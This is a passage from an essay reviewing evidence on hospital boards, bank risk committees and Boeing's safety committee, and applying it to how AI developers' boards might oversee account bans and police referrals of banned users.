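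Jha and Epstein compared the answers with national data on how well each hospital treated its patients. HealthLeaders reports that hospitals whose boards gave quality a high priority performed better. But the survey can't show that the boards caused the better care. A rich hospital can afford both good nurses and training for its directors, while a board facing bankruptcy has to think about money first. A chair may also be more willing to judge the chief executive on quality when the scores are already good.

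Jiang and colleagues (2009) studied specific board practices in 490 American hospitals, relying on what senior managers reported. The table below shows some of their results, as given in the systematic review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. Each cell compares hospitals that had the practice with those that didn't.

| Board practice | Score for recommended care | Mortality, adjusted for patients' risk |
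|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% against 80.2% | 6.2 against 7.9 |
| Puts quality on the meeting agenda | 83.2% against 78.5% | 6.5 against 8.6 |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% against 80.4% | 6.6 against 7.6 |
| Hears about corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% against 81.8% | 7.0 against 6.6 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant but suspiciously large for the effect of a committee alone, since few medical treatments cut mortality by a fifth. Hospitals that were already good probably created many of these committees. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

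Boards affect patients only through the people who run the wards, and until 2015 researchers knew little about how this worked, according to PSNet (2016). Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, surveyed hospitals in the United States and England about their boards and front-line managers. Better-managed hospitals gave better care, and hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers also monitored it more closely. This fits the idea that directors improve care by making managers pay attention, although it might also be that good managers send their boards useful data.

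Evidence from China is mixed. *How Does Management Matter for Hospital Performance?* found that hospitals with better management had fewer deaths from heart attacks. But *The hospital management practices in Chinese county hospitals*, a study of 95 smaller hospitals, found no significant link between management and quality. Most of those hospitals scored badly on management, so there may have been too few well-managed ones to show a benefit.

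Evidence from England gives less support to the idea that hospitals do better when their boards care more about quality. Fierce Healthcare reports that 72% of English chairs named patient safety or clinical effectiveness as the board's top oversight priority, compared with 31% of American chairs. English chairs also had more expertise and spent more of their time on quality. Yet Jha and Epstein found that the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker in England. Perhaps attention matters less once most boards are attentive, or perhaps something else explains why American hospitals with more engaged boards performed better. Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their own hospitals were.

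### Risk managers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of each bank's risk management from six facts. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average one.

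The weight given to each fact came from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination capturing the most variation between banks, and not from the researchers' own judgment. Nearly 70% of the time, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Between 1995 and 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. Banks with better controls also seemed to own fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference was no longer statistically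 significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, without the officer changing anything. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using each bank's index from the year before and by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture.

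Ellul and Yerramilli also used an instrumental variable. Many banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs. That figure helps predict the bank's own controls years later, but it shouldn't affect the bank's losses except through those controls. Strong controls were still linked to low tail risk. The method fails if banks of similar size had something else in common that made them safer, such as closer attention from regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

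They also examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits mainly with higher relative pay for the risk officer. But when they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither measure alone had a significant link to tail risk. The evidence for a separate effect of the committee is therefore much weaker than that for the whole index.

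Later research is less encouraging about committees. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found no sign that banks with a risk committee had lower risk or higher returns in the crisis than banks without one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made such committees compulsory for large banks, but banks that created one only because of the law didn't become less risky. Banks that had chosen to have one had lower tail risk, though their shares were more volatile overall. Among these banks, those with more risk expertise on their committees had fewer bad assets and earned better returns for the risk they took.

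The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli rated banks higher for having an experienced committee that met often, whereas Stulz and colleagues looked first at whether a bank had a committee. Creating a committee may do little if its members know nothing about the subject and rarely meet. This is a reason for caution about the White House Accord, under which six companies promised safety committees on the same day. Some of them may have been as reluctant as the banks that created committees only when a law required it. But the banks that volunteered may have been better run to begin with, so we can't conclude that volunteering makes a committee work.

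### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing's directors created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. A temporary committee had spent about four months reviewing how the company designed its planes, and the directors adopted its recommendations. The head of a new product safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing also opened Speak Up, an online channel where employees could report safety concerns confidentially. The Aerospace Safety Committee advised on executives' pay, but product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022.

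Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assembled 24 experts to carry it out. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024. Part of a Boeing plane had blown out over Portland the month before, but the experts didn't investigate that accident.

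Koenig (2024) reports that a review of Boeing found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. Many employees didn't know about the company's safety programme or understand its purpose. Boeing tracked safety with a dashboard of indicators, but few employees, and not all managers, knew what the indicators measured. The company counted how many people finished training courses but didn't measure whether they had learned anything.

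Employees also didn't trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous. They preferred to take concerns to their manager, and the experts couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved them. Sometimes a manager could investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command. Employees who filed a report didn't always learn the outcome.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect parts, approve designs or do other checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them into a separate unit to protect them from pressure, which the experts considered an improvement. But the experts thought retaliation was still possible through decisions about salaries and furloughs, and some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice. The experts asked for figures showing whether Boeing's reforms to this unit were working, but the company provided none.

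The experts studied the company rather than the committee's meetings and had no similar manufacturer to compare it with, so Boeing might have been worse without the committee. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them guarded. Still, the directors had a safety committee, a direct line to the head of product safety and a confidential channel for staff, and more than four years later many workers neither understood nor trusted the system. The reports that helped Boeing's directors defeat a shareholder suit in 2026 did not make up for this lack of trust. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the experts' recommendations.

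### Time on the agenda

A regular place on the agenda is the easiest of these practices to copy. *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda*, a study of European hospitals, also supports this practice, though it measured whether hospitals had put quality management systems in place, not whether more patients survived.

Bans and referrals need a fixed place on the agenda more than releases do, because they have no launch date that would prompt a committee to review them. Busy directors could put off the subject until after an attack.

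Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and concluded that the committees did challenge management, but that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. An AI developer's committee may soon have to deal with auditors' reports, incident reports and several governments' rules, nearly all of them about models. Even diligent members might then have little time for account bans.

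How directors use that time also matters. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017), in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, interviewed board members and watched meetings at 15 English healthcare organisations. The boards that were best at governing for quality improvement used data to improve care, not just to reassure themselves that it was acceptable. At an AI developer, most quarters will pass without a banned user attacking anyone. A board that wanted reassurance would accept that fact and move on instead of discussing the referrals its staff had argued about.

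### Counting rare harms

Hospital directors can see whether their patients are dying less often. In a hospital with 10,000 seriously ill patients a year, a fall in mortality from 7.9% to 6.2% means 170 fewer deaths. The total would normally vary by only about 50 in either direction by chance, so the board would notice the fall.

Suppose instead that an average of two users a year carry out attacks after an AI developer has banned them without telling the police, and that better oversight would halve that number. Even with no improvement, there would be a 41% chance of one attack or none in a given year. The developer would need roughly 20 years under each policy to have a good chance of detecting the change. Researchers can't solve this problem by comparing companies, as they did with hundreds of hospitals, because there are too few AI developers.

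Hospitals also measure whether doctors give the recommended treatment, such as aspirin after a heart attack. An AI developer can similarly measure how quickly reviewers report threats. But clinical trials have shown that aspirin saves lives, and there is no comparable evidence that police referrals prevent attacks, so a developer could follow its referral policy perfectly without knowing whether it was protecting anyone.

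The hospital approach works much better for wrongful bans, because these are common enough for auditors to count in a sample. Directors might also improve the treatment of banned users by reading a selection of appeals. McNatt, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation of hospital governing boards*, found that Ethiopian hospitals whose boards reviewed patients' complaints tended to give patients a better experience.

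Measuring wrongful bans well but missed cases badly creates a problem, especially if pay depends on the results. An executive whose bonus rose as wrongful bans fell could increase it by banning fewer people, and any extra missed cases might not be discovered for years.

Directors also need something to compare their figures with. The better-performing hospitals in Jiang's study used dashboards that compared their results with national ones. Hospital chairs greatly overestimated their hospitals' performance even when such comparisons existed. Directors of AI developers cannot look up a rival's rate of wrongful bans, so they could easily overestimate their own company's performance too.

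### A risk officer with standing

The banking studies give reasonable support for having a senior officer who can stand up to the people making money. The committee chairs Stulz and colleagues interviewed also stressed how much they valued direct access to senior risk staff. At OpenAI, a high-ranking officer who was responsible for enforcement risk and regularly met with a committee in private could challenge a blocked referral without relying on the executive in charge of both the investigators and the lawyers.

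But the bank results would be a misleading guide to how strict that officer should be. Tail risk measures the damage from loans and trades a bank should have avoided, but not the income lost by turning away good borrowers. Profits reflect some of that loss, because a bank that refuses too many good loans earns less interest, and banks with strong controls were more profitable. Wrongful bans cost an AI developer almost nothing, so if it judged its risk officer as a bank would, by the disasters avoided, the officer would have a strong incentive to ban too many people. The committee would have to hold the officer responsible for wrongful bans too.

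### Concerns that managers hear first

Boeing's experience suggests that most reviewers at an AI developer would take a concern to their own manager, even if they had a confidential route to the board. The experts recommended that Boeing record and track safety concerns that employees raise informally with managers. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a manager would have to log a reviewer's remark in the corridor that the company should have called the police.

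Anonymity would be harder to protect at an AI developer than at Boeing. Perhaps only two reviewers have read a particular user's conversations, and their manager knows who they are, whereas thousands of people may work on an aircraft. Reviewers would need protection from retaliation over pay, promotion and assignments, and someone outside their department to handle any complaint. They should also hear what happened to their report, or they may not make another.

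Hospitals that told directors about corrective action after adverse events had no lower mortality than other hospitals, which suggests that giving a board more information isn't enough by itself. One possible reason is that hospitals with more accidents had more to report. Another is that boards were hearing about problems that managers considered solved. By contrast, directors who learn within days that managers rejected a police referral can still ask them to contact the police.
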